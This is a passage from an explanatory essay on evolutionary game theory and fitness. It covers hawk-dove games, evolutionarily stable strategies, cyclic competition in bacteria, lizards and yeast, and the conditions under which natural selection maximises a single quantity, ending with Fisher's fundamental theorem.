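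Whether hawks or doves are fitter depends on the share of hawks in the population. Hawks are fitter when they make up 20% of the population, and doves are fitter when hawks make up 70%, even though the food, injuries and weather are the same in both cases.

The animals would also do better on average with no hawks than they do in the final mix. The population's average payoff is $2 - 5h^2$, which falls as the share of hawks rises. If a few hawks appear among doves, they spread because each does better than the doves around it, and the average drops from 2 to 1.2. Selection therefore leads away from the highest average in this game, although it raises the average from −3 to 1.2 in a population that starts with only hawks.

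Selection can lower average success even if one type is fitter at every frequency. If an injury reduces a hawk's success by only 2, two hawks earn an average of 1 each. A hawk then does better than a dove against either opponent, so hawks take over and the average falls from 2 to 1. Selection may still maximise some other quantity, but only under a condition that many frequency-dependent cases do not meet.

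In real fights, opponents are often unevenly matched or able to size each other up, contrary to the model's assumptions. Funnel-web spiders fighting over a web first vibrate it, which reveals their relative weights, and the lighter one retreats. Gluing a small lead weight to a likely loser can make it the winner. The model explains why restraint and aggression can coexist, but its 40% figure is not a prediction about any species.

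### Strategies that no rare newcomer can displace

In place of "best", biologists use the concept of an evolutionarily stable strategy, which follows from the population's resting point. Frozen Evolution's *Evolutionarily stable strategy* defines it as a strategy that no minority strategy can overcome once it prevails in a population. The biologist John Maynard Smith and the polymath George Price published the idea in 1973, and *Birth of the first ESS* traces it to an earlier, lost paper by Price on antlers and combat.

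Write $u(S,T)$ for the payoff to strategy $S$ against strategy $T$. Then $S$ is evolutionarily stable if, for every alternative $T$, either

$$u(S,S) > u(T,S),$$

or

$$u(S,S) = u(T,S) \quad \text{and} \quad u(S,T) > u(T,T).$$

In other words, a rare newcomer does worse than the resident, the type that already fills the population. If both types do equally well against the resident, the resident must do better than the newcomer in the occasional contests against newcomers.

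Dove fails this test, because a hawk among doves earns 4 and a dove earns 2. Hawk fails too, because a dove among hawks earns 0 and a hawk earns −3. A strategy passes if it acts as a hawk in 40% of its contests and as a dove in the rest. In a population of such animals, a hawk or a dove would earn 1.2, the same as the resident, so the first condition gives a tie. But the resident earns −1.2 against a hawk, while a hawk earns −3 against another hawk, and it earns 2.8 against a dove, while a dove earns 2 against another dove. Any newcomer therefore does slightly worse on average than the resident once its members start meeting one another.

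A stable strategy is not necessarily the best one for the population. These animals get 1.2 each, while animals in a population of doves get 2 each. A population can also have more than one stable strategy. In the butterfly example, each warning pattern is stable once nearly all the butterflies have it, so the pattern that became common first is likely to stay.

Stability also depends on which other strategies are possible. Maynard Smith and Price considered animals that fight with restraint but attack if their opponent does. In this game, such a retaliator earns 2 against doves and against its own type, and −3 against a hawk. A hawk among retaliators also earns −3, so it cannot spread, and the average stays at 2. However, this simple retaliator is not quite evolutionarily stable, because doves do equally well when there are no hawks. If chance raised the share of doves above five in seven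 (about 71%), hawks could spread again.

### Types that beat each other in a cycle

With three or more types, even a list of which type beats which may not give a ranking. In rock–paper–scissors, rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper and paper beats rock. Biologists call such a relation non-transitive. The three can't be scored so that the higher score always wins, because rock would have to score higher than itself.

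Over time, the most common type in such a population gives way to the type that beats it, which gives way to the next. In the standard model, each type's share of the population spirals towards a steady level if winning adds more to fitness than losing takes away. If losing takes away more, the swings grow until chance removes one of the types. Szolnoki, Mobilia and colleagues (2014), in *Cyclic dominance in evolutionary games*, review such cycles in lizards, in microbes, in marine organisms that overgrow one another, and among strategies in simulated games.

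Ascensao and colleagues found a milder failure of ranking in their bacteria. If one strain beats the ancestor by 0.5 and another beats it by 0.3, the first should beat the second by 0.2. For several combinations of strains, the measured results differed clearly from such predictions, typically by up to about 0.2 in either direction. Errors of that size don't necessarily produce a cycle, but they mean that two types' scores against a common reference may not show which would win in direct competition.

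### Bacteria that poison their rivals

Some strains of *E. coli* make colicins, toxins that kill other strains of the same species. In 2002, biologists at Stanford and Yale used three strains, each of which outcompetes one of the others, to test whether such a cycle could preserve diversity. The producer kills the sensitive strain, but making the toxin slows its growth. The resistant strain survives the toxin and outgrows the producer, but its resistance makes it harder to take in nutrients, so the sensitive strain outgrows it. Over a day in liquid, the resistant strain grew 1.91 times as much as the producer and 0.59 times as much as the sensitive strain, on a logarithmic scale.

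The researchers grew the three together for a week, or about 66 generations, moving a sample to fresh food each day. In one treatment, the bacteria lived in shaken flasks. In another, the bacteria grew on the surface of plates, and the researchers pressed each plate onto velvet and then pressed a fresh plate onto the same velvet, which preserved the spatial pattern. In a third, they pressed each plate onto the velvet several times at different angles, which scrambled the pattern. Each treatment had three replicates.

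All three strains remained abundant on the undisturbed plates. In the flasks and on the scrambled plates, only the resistant strain remained at detectable levels. Mixing spread the toxin everywhere and eliminated the sensitive strain, leaving the resistant strain with no faster-growing competitor. On the undisturbed plates, patches of each strain expanded into one neighbour while losing ground to another. The strains and their food were the same in each case, so the resistant strain's success depended on whether the strains were mixed.

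The scrambled plates are the most informative part of the design because they rule out the difference between growing in liquid and growing on a solid surface as the cause. But the researchers stopped after only a week because new resistant mutants were arising from the sensitive strain. Their simulations also showed that a cycle alone isn't enough for coexistence, because the community can collapse even with local interactions if making toxin or resisting it reduces fitness too much or too little.

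The experiment is good evidence of how a cycle can work, but weaker evidence of how often cycles sustain diversity in nature. *Spatial structure*, a review of microbial communities, describes natural populations in which producers, sensitive strains and resistant strains coexist. In 2004, Benjamin Kirkup and Margaret Riley reported signs of the cycle in mouse intestines, but other researchers were unconvinced, according to The Scientist's *Bacterial rock-paper-scissors*.

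*Survival of the weakest in non-transitive asymmetric interactions* describes three engineered *E. coli* strains that form a cycle, each with a toxin that kills one of the others. The strain with the weakest toxin can be the one that survives, because if X kills Y only weakly, Y stays common and kills Z, which would otherwise have killed X.

### Three kinds of male lizard

Side-blotched lizards in California are the best-known case in wild animals. *An introduction to evolutionary game theory* (Hilbe, 2025) opens with Barry Sinervo and Curtis Lively's field study of them. Orange-throated males are aggressive and hold large territories with several females. Blue-throated males defend smaller territories. Yellow-throated males have no territory, resemble females, and mate by stealth. Orange males take females from blue males, yellow males sneak into orange males' territories, and blue males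 guard their mates closely enough to keep yellow males out.

From 1990 to 1995, Sinervo and Lively marked the lizards on a 250-metre sandstone outcrop and mapped their movements. They had data on 62 to 127 males a year from 1991 to 1995. They estimated a male's fitness by counting the females found only on his home range and adding his share of those whose ranges overlapped those of several males. Blue males were common in 1991, orange in 1992, yellow in 1993–94, and blue again in 1995.

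The effects of neighbours broadly fitted the cycle. In 1992, a blue male had 0.11 fewer females to himself for each orange neighbour, and a yellow male had 0.23 more. In 1995, an orange male lost a share of 0.55 females to each yellow neighbour. Some estimates rest on few encounters. In 1993, orange males gained 1.10 females per blue neighbour but had only 0.09 such neighbours on average. A single cycle at one site could also have been a coincidence, and the number of females on a territory is only a rough guide to the number of surviving offspring.

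In *Evolutionary games, climate and the generation of diversity*, Friedman, Magnani and colleagues (2017) analysed about 25 years of records from the original site and 14 from three others, which the team had stocked with different mixes of colours. They estimated each colour's success from the changes in its share between generations, a measure that reflects survival as well as mating. Yellow still did best where orange was common, orange where blue was common, and blue where yellow was common.

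But each colour did worst where it was common. Orange can spread among blue males, as in the simple cycle, but blue can also spread among orange males. Two colours on their own could therefore coexist, as hawks and doves do, whereas in the simple cycle one would eliminate the other.

Friedman and colleagues separated these effects from those of density and temperature. If both stayed at their average levels, the shares would settle near 38% orange, 40% blue and 22% yellow within eight years, even from a very uneven start. In the model, hot summers and changes in population size keep shifting this balance point, which would explain why the population keeps oscillating every four or five years. The same weather may also explain why the oscillations at the four sites roughly synchronised within a decade. Elsewhere in the species' range, yellow has disappeared independently seven times and blue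 twice, so the game does not preserve all three colours everywhere.

Later genetic work suggests that the three competing types of male reflect only two heritable types. Corl, Guzman and colleagues (2026), in *The genetics, evolution, and maintenance of a biological rock-paper-scissors game*, found two versions of a stretch of regulatory DNA, one associated with orange males and one with blue. Yellow males appear to have the same genetic background as blue males but to develop differently, so one heritable type may produce either of two behaviours. Corl and colleagues' simulations suggest that such a system preserves the colours better than three separate gene versions would.

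Other lizard species with several colour types do not necessarily use the same strategies. *No evidence for differential sociosexual behavior and space use* reports that a search for similar behavioural differences among the colour types of the European common wall lizard found none.

### A yeast that lost to its ancestor

The competing types of bacteria and lizards live alongside each other. A cycle among successive generations of one lineage would be stranger, because each new type has replaced the one before it and so should be better than all the earlier ones. Biologists can test for such a cycle in microbes, because they can freeze the ancestors and revive them later.

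Buskirk, Rokes and Lang (2020), in *Adaptive evolution of nontransitive fitness in yeast*, studied one of about 600 yeast populations that had evolved for 1,000 generations. They competed cells from the start (the ancestor), generation 335 (intermediate) and generation 1,000 (late) in pairs, for 50 generations at several starting ratios. The intermediate yeast was 3.8% fitter than the ancestor, and the late yeast was 1.2% fitter than the intermediate. Adding these gains predicts that the late yeast would be 5.0% fitter than the ancestor, but it often lost to the ancestor unless it started above a certain share of the population.

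The cause was a virus in the ancestor's cells. The virus makes a toxin that kills other yeast, and it also makes its host immune to that toxin. Mutant viruses that no longer made the toxin outcompeted working ones within each cell, so by generation 335 the lineage had lost the toxin but kept the immunity. With no toxin left in the population, it later lost the immunity as well. Meanwhile, the yeast's own genes had improved. The late yeast therefore grew well among its contemporaries but was vulnerable to the ancestor, which was no longer in the population. When Buskirk and colleagues removed the virus from the ancestor, the late yeast won by 4.3% at every starting ratio, which confirms that the virus was responsible.

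Greig and Ono (2021), in *Failure to progress*, say the result confirms that natural selection can sometimes reduce fitness. That is true if fitness is measured in the ancestor's population. But each replacement increased fitness in the conditions where it took place. The experiment undermines the assumption that a series of such gains must produce a type that would beat every earlier one.

How often this happens is unclear. Buskirk and colleagues demonstrated the full reversal in only one lineage, but the changes behind it were common. Of 142 populations from the same experiment, about half had lost or weakened the toxin by generation 1,000, and about a tenth had also lost the immunity. *Hunger Artists* recounts an earlier report, by Charlotte Paquin and Julian Adams, of successive yeast types that did not form a consistent ranking. Buskirk and colleagues doubt that those types were ancestor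 and descendant. Paquin and Adams counted four replacements in 245 generations, but even a mutant with a 30% advantage would have needed about 150 generations to take over a population that large. They probably compared lineages that were living at the same time.

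## When natural selection maximises a single quantity

Type B in the wet-and-dry example doubles its numbers every year. At that rate, one plant would have about $10^{30}$ descendants after a century. Long before then, the plants would shade one another and run short of water, and each would leave only one surviving offspring on average. Any type that becomes common changes its own environment in this way. *When Does Evolution Optimize?* (Metz, Mylius and Diekmann, 1996) starts from this feedback and works out exactly when selection maximises a single quantity.

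### The growth rate of a rare newcomer

Their basic measure of fitness is $\rho(X,E)$, the long-run growth rate that type $X$ would have in environment $E$ if it were too rare to affect $E$ itself. In a constant environment this is the ordinary growth rate. For annual plants in a fluctuating environment, it is the logarithm of the geometric mean. A type with a negative $\rho$ disappears, while a type with a positive $\rho$ can spread, although a single mutant may still die out by chance.

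The environment that a newcomer meets depends on the resident. Metz and colleagues write $E_{attr}(X)$ for the environment that type $X$ creates once its population has settled down, either to a steady size or to a lasting pattern of fluctuation. (The subscript stands for "attractor", the mathematical term for such a pattern.) The invasion fitness of $Y$ among residents of type $X$ is then $\rho(Y,E_{attr}(X))$. For the resident itself,

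$$\rho(X,E_{attr}(X)) = 0,$$

because a population with a positive long-run growth rate would grow without limit, and one with a negative rate would go extinct.

Every established type therefore has the same fitness in its own environment, so this fitness cannot show which of two types is better. A biologist has to put one type into the environment that the other creates. Suppose wet and dry years alternate and crowding kills the same fraction of A's and B's seedlings. When B is the resident, half the seedlings survive and B replaces itself. A has a geometric mean of 1.73 without crowding, so it would multiply by 0.87 a year and die out. When A is the resident, the geometric mean of seedling survival is 58%, so B would multiply by 1.15 a year and take over.

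### The exact condition

An optimisation principle is a number $\psi(X)$, computed from the type $X$ alone, that evolution maximises no matter which constraints limit the available types. The condition on constraints is essential because without it, a biologist could work out the result of evolution by some other method and then invent a function that peaks there (Gyllenberg, Metz and Service, 2011, *When do optimisation arguments make evolutionary sense?*).

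The theorem, which Metz and colleagues published in a journal as *When does evolution optimize?* (2008), is that an optimisation principle exists if and only if there are functions $\psi$ of the type and $\phi$ of the environment such that

$$\text{sign}\,\rho(X,E) = \text{sign}\,[\psi(X) + \phi(E)]$$

for every type $X$ and every environment $E$ that a resident can create. The sign of a number is positive, negative or zero. In words, one number measures how well the type copes, another measures how favourable the environment is, and the type grows if their sum is above zero. In the example of A and B with crowding, $\psi$ is the logarithm of a type's geometric mean without crowding and $\phi$ is the average logarithm of the fraction of seedlings that survive. This $\psi$ holds only for one climate. If wet years became more common, the geometric means would change and A might come out ahead.

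The formula implies an optimisation principle. A resident $X$ has zero growth in its own environment, so $\phi(E_{attr}(X)) = -\psi(X)$. The growth rate of a newcomer $Y$ in that environment therefore has the sign of $\psi(Y) - \psi(X)$, so $Y$ can invade if its $\psi$ is higher than the resident's and cannot if it is lower. Each replacement raises $\psi$ until no available type has a higher value.

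The converse also holds, though less obviously. Suppose that maximising some $\psi$ gives the right result under every constraint. One possible constraint is that only two types exist, $X$ and $Y$. If $\psi(Y)$ is higher, evolution must end with $Y$, so $Y$ must be able to invade $X$ but not the reverse. If the values are equal, neither type can have an advantage. Define $\phi(E_{attr}(X))$ as $-\psi(X)$, where $E_{attr}(X)$ is the environment that $X$ creates. The sign of $\psi(Y) + \phi(E_{attr}(X))$ then matches the sign of $Y$'s growth rate for every pair, as the formula requires, so no other kind of optimisation principle is possible.

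### Better competitors in a worse environment

Since $\phi(E_{attr}(X)) = -\psi(X)$, every replacement that raises $\psi$ makes the environment less favourable by the same amount. Evolution ends with the environment that is worst for the organisms, among those that the available types can create. Metz and colleagues therefore call $\phi$ a pessimisation principle.

In one of their examples, birds need a nest site to breed. There are 100 sites, each breeding bird raises 3 young, and half of all birds, old and young, survive the winter. For simplicity, each bird breeds alone and its young inherit its type. Every spring, 200 survivors compete for the 100 sites, and the losers leave for good. Each bird has an even chance of getting a site, and those that get one leave an average of two birds the next spring, counting themselves if they survive. The average across all competitors is therefore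 one, so the type just replaces itself.

A mutant that raises 4 young leaves $0.5 \times 5 \times 0.5 = 1.25$ birds a year, and takes over. Then 250 birds compete for the 100 sites each spring, so the chance of getting one falls to 40%, and the old type would leave only $0.4 \times 4 \times 0.5 = 0.8$. Evolution has maximised the number of young per nest and minimised each bird's chance of getting a site, while the number of breeding birds has stayed at 100.

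Two older rules of ecology are special cases. If types compete only for one limiting resource, the type that can persist on the least of it wins. If crowding harms individuals only through the total density of the population, the type that sustains the highest density wins.

### Which environments count

Biologists often justify the assumption that selection maximises a quantity such as energy intake by arguing that a more efficient animal does better in any environment. Metz and colleagues observe that the argument should refer to any *relevant* environment, and that hardly anybody says so. The relevant environments are those that the available types can create as residents. The optimisation principle would hold even if a trait were fatal in an environment that none of them creates.

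The theorem also does not require the types' growth rates to rank in the same order in every relevant environment, because it concerns only whether each type grows or shrinks. One of three scenarios in *Effects of evolution on niche displacement and emergent population properties* (Rohr and Loeuille, 2022) shows the difference between these two conditions. A type's growth rate is $r - \alpha N$, where $r$ is its rate in an empty habitat, $N$ is the number of individuals present and $\alpha$ is the amount by which each individual reduces the rate. Suppose a fast type has $r = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.01$, and a slow type has $r = 0.6$ and $\alpha = 0.005$.

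| Individuals present | Growth rate of fast type | Growth rate of slow type |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 80 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 100 (fast type resident) | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| 120 (slow type resident) | −0.2 | 0.0 |

The ranking reverses at 80 individuals, but a rank reversal does not rule out an optimisation principle. The slow type can invade the fast one but not vice versa, so selection maximises the number of individuals at which a type stops growing ($r/\alpha$), which is 100 for the fast type and 120 for the slow type. The theorem requires that the relevant environments can be ordered from good to bad, so that the types stop growing in a fixed order as conditions get worse.

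Natural selection can also maximise a single quantity when the population isn't steady. Metz and colleagues find an optimisation principle in a well-known model whose populations can fluctuate chaotically. Gyllenberg and colleagues add that, with a plausible trade-off between fast growth and tolerance of crowding, evolution in this model generally leads to types with stable populations.

### Cycles and other obstacles

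A three-way cycle rules out any optimisation principle. If $Y$ can invade $X$, $Z$ can invade $Y$, and $X$ can invade $Z$, then $\psi$ would have to satisfy

$$\psi(X) < \psi(Y) < \psi(Z) < \psi(X),$$

which is impossible for the same reason that rock, paper and scissors cannot be scored. A single cycle is enough, even if all the other types fit into a neat ranking.

Two types can also be enough. Hawks and doves can each invade a population of the other (when injuries are costly), so each would need a higher $\psi$ than its rival. Two warning patterns on butterflies can each keep the other out, which leads to the same contradiction. Gyllenberg and colleagues report that, under mild technical assumptions, these are the only obstacles. If no two types can invade each other, no two types exclude each other, and there are no cycles, then some $\psi$ exists. (Certain ties also count as failures.)

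A biologist can therefore test a model without knowing what $\psi$ might be. The usual tool is a pairwise invasibility plot, with the resident's trait on the horizontal axis and the newcomer's on the vertical axis. Shading marks every combination in which the newcomer can invade. If an optimisation principle exists, swapping the resident and the newcomer always reverses the outcome. A plot that passes this test may still contain a cycle, so the biologist also has to check for cycles.

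By this standard, many cases of frequency dependence are compatible with a $\psi$, because only a change in the sign of a strain's advantage rules one out. In many of the *E. coli* pairs in the last section, the advantage shrinks as a strain becomes common but keeps the same sign. *Frequency dependence 3.0* (Metz and Geritz, 2016) proposes calling a model frequency-independent whenever its types can be ranked by which can invade which, a condition equivalent to having an optimisation principle.

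### Growth rate or lifetime offspring

Life histories are the ages and rates at which organisms mature, breed and die. The two main candidates for $\psi$ in the study of life histories are $r$, the growth rate per unit of time in a constant environment, and $R_0$, the expected number of offspring over a lifetime. Either can be used to tell whether a type is growing, because $r$ is positive exactly when $R_0$ is above 1. But ranking two growing types by $r$ can give a different order from ranking them by $R_0$.

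Evolution may maximise $R_0$ in some fixed environment, such as an uncrowded one, while crowding keeps $R_0$ equal to 1 in the environment the resident has created. Biologists sometimes make both claims without specifying the environment, so the claims sound contradictory. Writing the environment into the notation removes the apparent contradiction.

Which of the two evolution maximises, if either, depends on how crowding acts. If crowding adds the same death rate $\mu(E)$ to every individual of every age and type, then

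$$r(X,E) = r(X,E_0) - \mu(E),$$

where $E_0$ is the uncrowded environment, and the type with the highest uncrowded $r$ wins. If crowding instead multiplies every type's lifetime offspring by the same factor $c(E)$, then

$$R_0(X,E) = c(E)\,R_0(X,E_0),$$

and the type with the highest uncrowded $R_0$ wins.

The two types described earlier both have an $R_0$ of 2 but grow at rates of 0.1 and 0.2. If crowding raises both death rates by the same amount, the slower type stops growing when the increase reaches 0.1. The faster type still grows at 0.1, so it takes over. If crowding instead halves both birth rates, both types just replace themselves and neither has an advantage.

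The general condition for selection to maximise $r$ in whichever relevant environment a biologist picks is that all these environments rank the types by $r$ in the same order. The condition for $R_0$ has the same form. Both are stricter than the condition for an optimisation principle to exist. The fast and slow types in the table have an optimisation principle, but selection does not maximise their growth rate in an empty habitat.

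The difference matters in epidemiology, where $R_0$ is the number of new infections that one case causes in an otherwise uninfected population. Gyllenberg and colleagues write that theorists long treated it as near-dogma that diseases evolve to maximise $R_0$. This is correct in one of their models, because crowding lowers the hosts' birth rate. In another, crowding by healthy hosts raises the death rate of all hosts, and a strain with a lower $R_0$ can outcompete one with a higher $R_0$.

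Suppose hosts have a birth rate of 1 and a death rate of $0.1 + S$, where $S$ is the density of healthy hosts. (Infected hosts do not reproduce or recover.) A strain with transmission rate $\beta$ that raises its host's death rate by $\alpha$ causes

$$\frac{\beta S}{\alpha + 0.1 + S}$$

new infections per case. Let a mild strain have $\beta = 2$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, and a severe strain $\beta = 3$ and $\alpha = 0.5$. Without the disease, $S$ settles at 0.9, where a severe case would cause 1.8 infections and a mild one about 1.64. But once the severe strain is established, it has reduced $S$ to 0.3, and a mild case causes 1.2 infections against the severe strain's 1. The mild strain spreads and reduces $S$ to 0.2, where a severe case causes only 0.75.

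The severe strain does better in the uninfected population because crowding already kills many hosts there, so the deaths it causes reduce its spread less. Once the disease has thinned out the hosts, infected animals that it does not kill can live longer, so the mild strain gains more from keeping them alive. This model still has an optimisation principle, but it is not $R_0$. If infected hosts also contribute to the crowding, the numbers of healthy and infected hosts affect the disease in different ways, and no optimisation principle exists.

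### One organism with three best ages to mature

Metz and colleagues apply the theorem to a simple animal that spends a period $T$ as a juvenile. In an uncrowded environment, juveniles die at a rate of 0.25 and adults at a rate of 0.5, and an adult gives birth at a rate of $T - 1$. Waiting longer makes an adult more fertile, but fewer animals live to become adults. A fraction $e^{-0.25T}$ of juveniles survive, and the average adult lives for $1/0.5 = 2$ units of time, so

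$$R_0 = \frac{(T-1)\,e^{-0.25T}}{0.5}.$$

The best $T$ depends on what crowding does.

Suppose first that crowding divides everyone's birth rate by the same factor. It then divides $R_0$ by that factor too, so the type with the highest uncrowded $R_0$ wins. The logarithm of $R_0$ is $\ln(T-1) - 0.25T$ plus a constant, which is highest when

$$\frac{1}{T-1} = 0.25.$$

This gives $T = 5$. The uncrowded $R_0$ is then about 2.29, so the population stops growing when crowding has cut births by that factor.

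If crowding adds equally to the death rates of juveniles and adults, the type with the highest uncrowded $r$ wins. For a population growing at rate $r$, the standard equation is

$$(T-1)\,e^{-(r+0.25)T} = r + 0.5.$$

At the best $T$, a tiny change in $T$ leaves $r$ the same, which requires $1/(T-1) = r + 0.25$. Substituting this into the equation leaves

$$(T-1)\,e^{-T/(T-1)} = \frac{1}{T-1} + 0.25.$$

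Both sides are about 0.64 at $T = 3.57$, and the growth rate there is about 0.140.

When crowding kills only juveniles, their death rate rises until the resident's $R_0$ falls to 1. For a type with juvenile period $T$, this happens when the juvenile death rate reaches

$$\frac{\ln[2(T-1)]}{T}.$$

The type that can withstand the highest juvenile death rate wins, because it can still grow when the others are shrinking. Setting the derivative of this rate with respect to $T$ to zero gives $\ln[2(T-1)] = T/(T-1)$. The solution is $T \approx 3.16$, where the juvenile death rate is about 0.463.

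Each of the three types is the best by one measure and not by the other two:

| Juvenile period $T$ | Uncrowded $r$ | Uncrowded $R_0$ | Highest juvenile death rate it withstands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.16 | 0.137 | 1.96 | **0.463** |
| 3.57 | **0.140** | 2.11 | 0.459 |
| 5.00 | 0.122 | **2.29** | 0.416 |

The animals, their trade-off and their uncrowded birth and death rates are the same in each case. Each form of crowding has an optimisation principle, so "best" has a meaning under it that does not depend on which type is resident. But the quantity that evolution maximises depends on how crowding acts in the animals' surroundings, so it cannot be determined from their uncrowded traits alone.

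Knowing the optimisation principle may not be enough to predict what a biologist will observe in the field. Suppose that crowding stretches every animal's juvenile period by the same factor, perhaps because food is scarce, without making the adults more fertile. The optimisation principle and the uncrowded period of 3.16 are the same as with extra juvenile deaths, but stretching makes the observed period about 5.85. If the adult death rate were 0.25 instead of 0.5, the observed period would be about 2.39 under juvenile deaths and 6.87 under stretching. A higher adult death rate would therefore lead to later maturity under juvenile deaths but earlier maturity under stretching. In the companion article, *Even in the odd cases when evolution optimizes* (2008), Metz and colleagues examine six forms of crowding and find three optimisation principles, with no general link between the principle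 and the pattern it produces.

### How often the condition holds

The theorem requires everything about a type that affects whether it grows to reduce to one number, and everything about its surroundings to do the same. Gyllenberg and colleagues call this condition "highly nongeneric", meaning that a model that satisfies it will stop doing so after almost any small change. Metz and Geritz call frequency independence, in their sense, "exceedingly rare" in realistic models.

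In Rohr and Loeuille's three scenarios, the quantities that evolution maximises depend on what the trait affects. If it affects only the growth rate in an empty habitat, evolution maximises that rate, population size and the speed at which the population recovers from a disturbance. If it also affects how much an individual suffers from crowding, as with the fast and slow types, only population size is certain to increase. If the strength of competition between two individuals depends on the traits of both, evolution generally maximises none of the three quantities.

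If birds with similar beaks compete for the same seeds, a bird with an unusual beak has more food to itself. Two types can then each invade a population of the other. In one of Rohr and Loeuille's examples, the population evolves towards a single trait value and then splits into two types that move apart. The total population grows as the two types compete less, but it does not reach the largest size possible.

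Natural selection can still maximise a single quantity, for example when the strength of competition is the product of one factor for the individual that suffers it and another for the individual that causes it. That quantity is the growth rate in an empty habitat divided by the first factor. Rohr and Loeuille acknowledge that it is rarely of practical interest, and they conclude that optimisation arguments fail for most traits.

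These are judgements about models, and nobody has surveyed real species to see how many satisfy the condition. Metz and colleagues said in 1996 that they did not know which physiological mechanisms would satisfy it. They suspected that optimisation principles are common in the literature because biologists, knowingly or not, build their models that way. Biologists chose to study the lizards and the colicin-producing bacteria for their unusual interactions, so these are not a fair sample either. The theory gives good reason to expect failures whenever organisms affect each other in more than one way, but it does not predict how large those failures usually are.

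### Why optimisation models often work anyway

Biologists have used optimisation models successfully for decades, and this is possible even if the condition almost never holds. Gyllenberg and colleagues point out that an evolutionarily stable type has the highest invasion fitness in the environment it creates. A biologist who measures the present environment and works out which type would do best there can therefore get the right answer without an optimisation principle.

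The maturation example shows how well this can work. In all three cases, the favoured type satisfies $1/(T-1) = \mu_J$, where $\mu_J$ is the juvenile death rate in the crowded environment. That rate is 0.25 when crowding cuts births, 0.39 when it adds to all deaths and 0.463 when it kills only juveniles, which gives $T$ values of 5, 3.57 and 3.16. A biologist could therefore find the favoured $T$ by measuring $\mu_J$ in the field, without knowing how crowding acts. In the resident's own environment, the same $T$ maximises both $r$ and $R_0$, with $r$ at 0 and $R_0$ at 1, so the choice between them would not matter.

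But this method takes the environment as given, so it cannot predict how the organisms will evolve if conditions change. For example, a fishery might start to kill more adults. The juvenile death rate might stay at 0.25 if crowding acts only on births, but it would change if crowding acts on juveniles. A measurement from before the fishery opened would not show which is the case. Gyllenberg and colleagues give fishing rules and global warming as cases in which predictions made this way are of little use.

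A second defence of optimisation models is that the condition may hold approximately. Metz and Geritz show that an exact optimisation principle is equivalent to writing the invasion fitness of $Y$ among residents $X$ as

$$f(Y,X)\,[\psi(Y) - \psi(X)],$$

where $f$ is always positive. They also define weak frequency dependence, a case in which this is almost true, and examine which results survive. A small departure from the formula cannot change the result of a contest between clearly unequal types. If a newcomer's higher $\psi$ is worth 5% in growth, an effect of 1% in the other direction will not stop it. But as evolution approaches the highest $\psi$, the remaining types differ less, and the same 1% may decide which of them wins or allow two to coexist. An approximate principle is therefore more reliable for predicting the general direction of evolution than for predicting exactly where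 it ends.

### Finding the result without an optimisation principle

Where there is no $\psi$, biologists work out which type would do best in each environment and which environment each type creates. They then look for a type $X^*$ that does best in the environment it creates. They also have to check that evolution can reach $X^*$ from other starting points, because a population may never approach $X^*$ even if no rival can invade it.

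The sex ratio is a simple case. If 30% of the young in a population are male, a mother whose offspring are 70% male has about 38% more grandchildren than average. If 70% are male, a mother whose offspring are 30% male has the same advantage. Each type can invade the other, so no $\psi$ exists. But when one sex is scarce, the best reply is to have only offspring of that sex, so an equal split is the only strategy that is a best reply to itself.

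For traits that change gradually, biologists often use adaptive dynamics, which models evolution as a series of small mutations, each invading the population that the last one produced. In some of these models, selection leads a population to a trait value that mutants with either higher or lower values can invade, and the population splits in two. The stable result is then a combination of types, none of which would be stable alone.

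These methods have their own assumptions. Adaptive dynamics usually assumes that organisms breed true. In sexual species, the best type may need two different versions of a gene, and some of its offspring will then be other types. Another central assumption is that evolution is much slower than ecological change, so that a population settles down before the next mutant arrives (Lion, 2018). But on Daphne Major, a single drought could change the finches' average beak size within a generation, while the food supply was still changing.

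## Proposed measures of fitness that hold in every environment

Where an optimisation principle exists, it applies only to the environments that the available types can create. Some biologists have looked for something more general, either a measure of fitness that means the same thing in every environment or a law about fitness that holds however the environment changes. The best-known candidate is a theorem that Ronald Fisher published in 1930 and compared to the second law of thermodynamics.

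### Fisher's fundamental theorem

According to Fisher's "fundamental theorem of natural selection", a population's fitness increases at a rate equal to its current genetic variance in fitness. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so it is never negative. The theorem therefore seems to imply that selection never lowers average fitness, in any species or environment.

In the field of types A and B, half the plants are A and half are B. In a wet year, each A plant leaves 3 offspring and each B plant leaves 2, so average fitness is 2.5 and the variance is 0.25. When generations do not overlap, the predicted increase in average fitness is the variance divided by the average, which is 0.1. A's share rises to 60%, so if the next year is also wet, average fitness is $0.6 \times 3 + 0.4 \times 2 = 2.6$, as predicted.

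But if the next year is dry, average fitness falls to $0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 2 = 1.4$. For decades, geneticists thought Fisher was describing the total change in average fitness, and many concluded that his theorem held only under special conditions. Price (1972), in *Fisher's 'fundamental theorem' made clear*, argued that Fisher meant only the part of the change caused by natural selection, with the environment held fixed. On this reading, the fall from 2.5 to 1.4 combines a gain of 0.1 from selection with a loss of 1.2 from the change in the weather, and the theorem covers only the gain, which it gives exactly.

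In Price's interpretation, selection always makes a population fitter for the conditions of a moment earlier. This may leave it less fit for the conditions that follow. If A's share had stayed at 50%, average fitness in the dry year would have been 1.5 instead of 1.4.

Fisher's idea of the environment was also very broad and included the mix of types in the population. In the earlier hawk-dove example, suppose each animal has ten offspring before any contests and 20% of the animals are hawks. Hawks then average 12.6 offspring and doves 11.6, so selection alone raises average fitness by about 0.014. As hawks spread, however, every animal meets more of them, which lowers average fitness by about 0.042. Average fitness therefore falls by about 0.028 overall, although the food and the weather have stayed the same.

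Sexual reproduction complicates the calculation, because a gene's effect can depend on the gene it is paired with. Fisher estimated each gene's average effect by fitting a straight line to the fitnesses of the different combinations. The variance in his theorem is only the part of the variance in fitness that this line accounts for, called the additive genetic variance. Grafen (2018), in *The left hand side of the Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, gives an example in which individuals with two copies of a gene have a fitness of 1.2, those with one copy 1.0 and those with none 0.9. These groups start at 20%, 40% and 40% of the population, respectively.

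| Change in average fitness after one generation | Random mating | Self-fertilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher's part | +0.0114 | +0.0114 |
| Effect of how genes pair up | −0.0041 | +0.0106 |
| Total | +0.0074 | +0.0220 |

Grafen argues that only Fisher's part belongs to natural selection. Reshuffling genes can change the average of any trait, such as height, even if every individual is equally fit, so the second row of the table cannot be selection. He also excludes later changes in each type's fitness because, he says, selection has no foresight.

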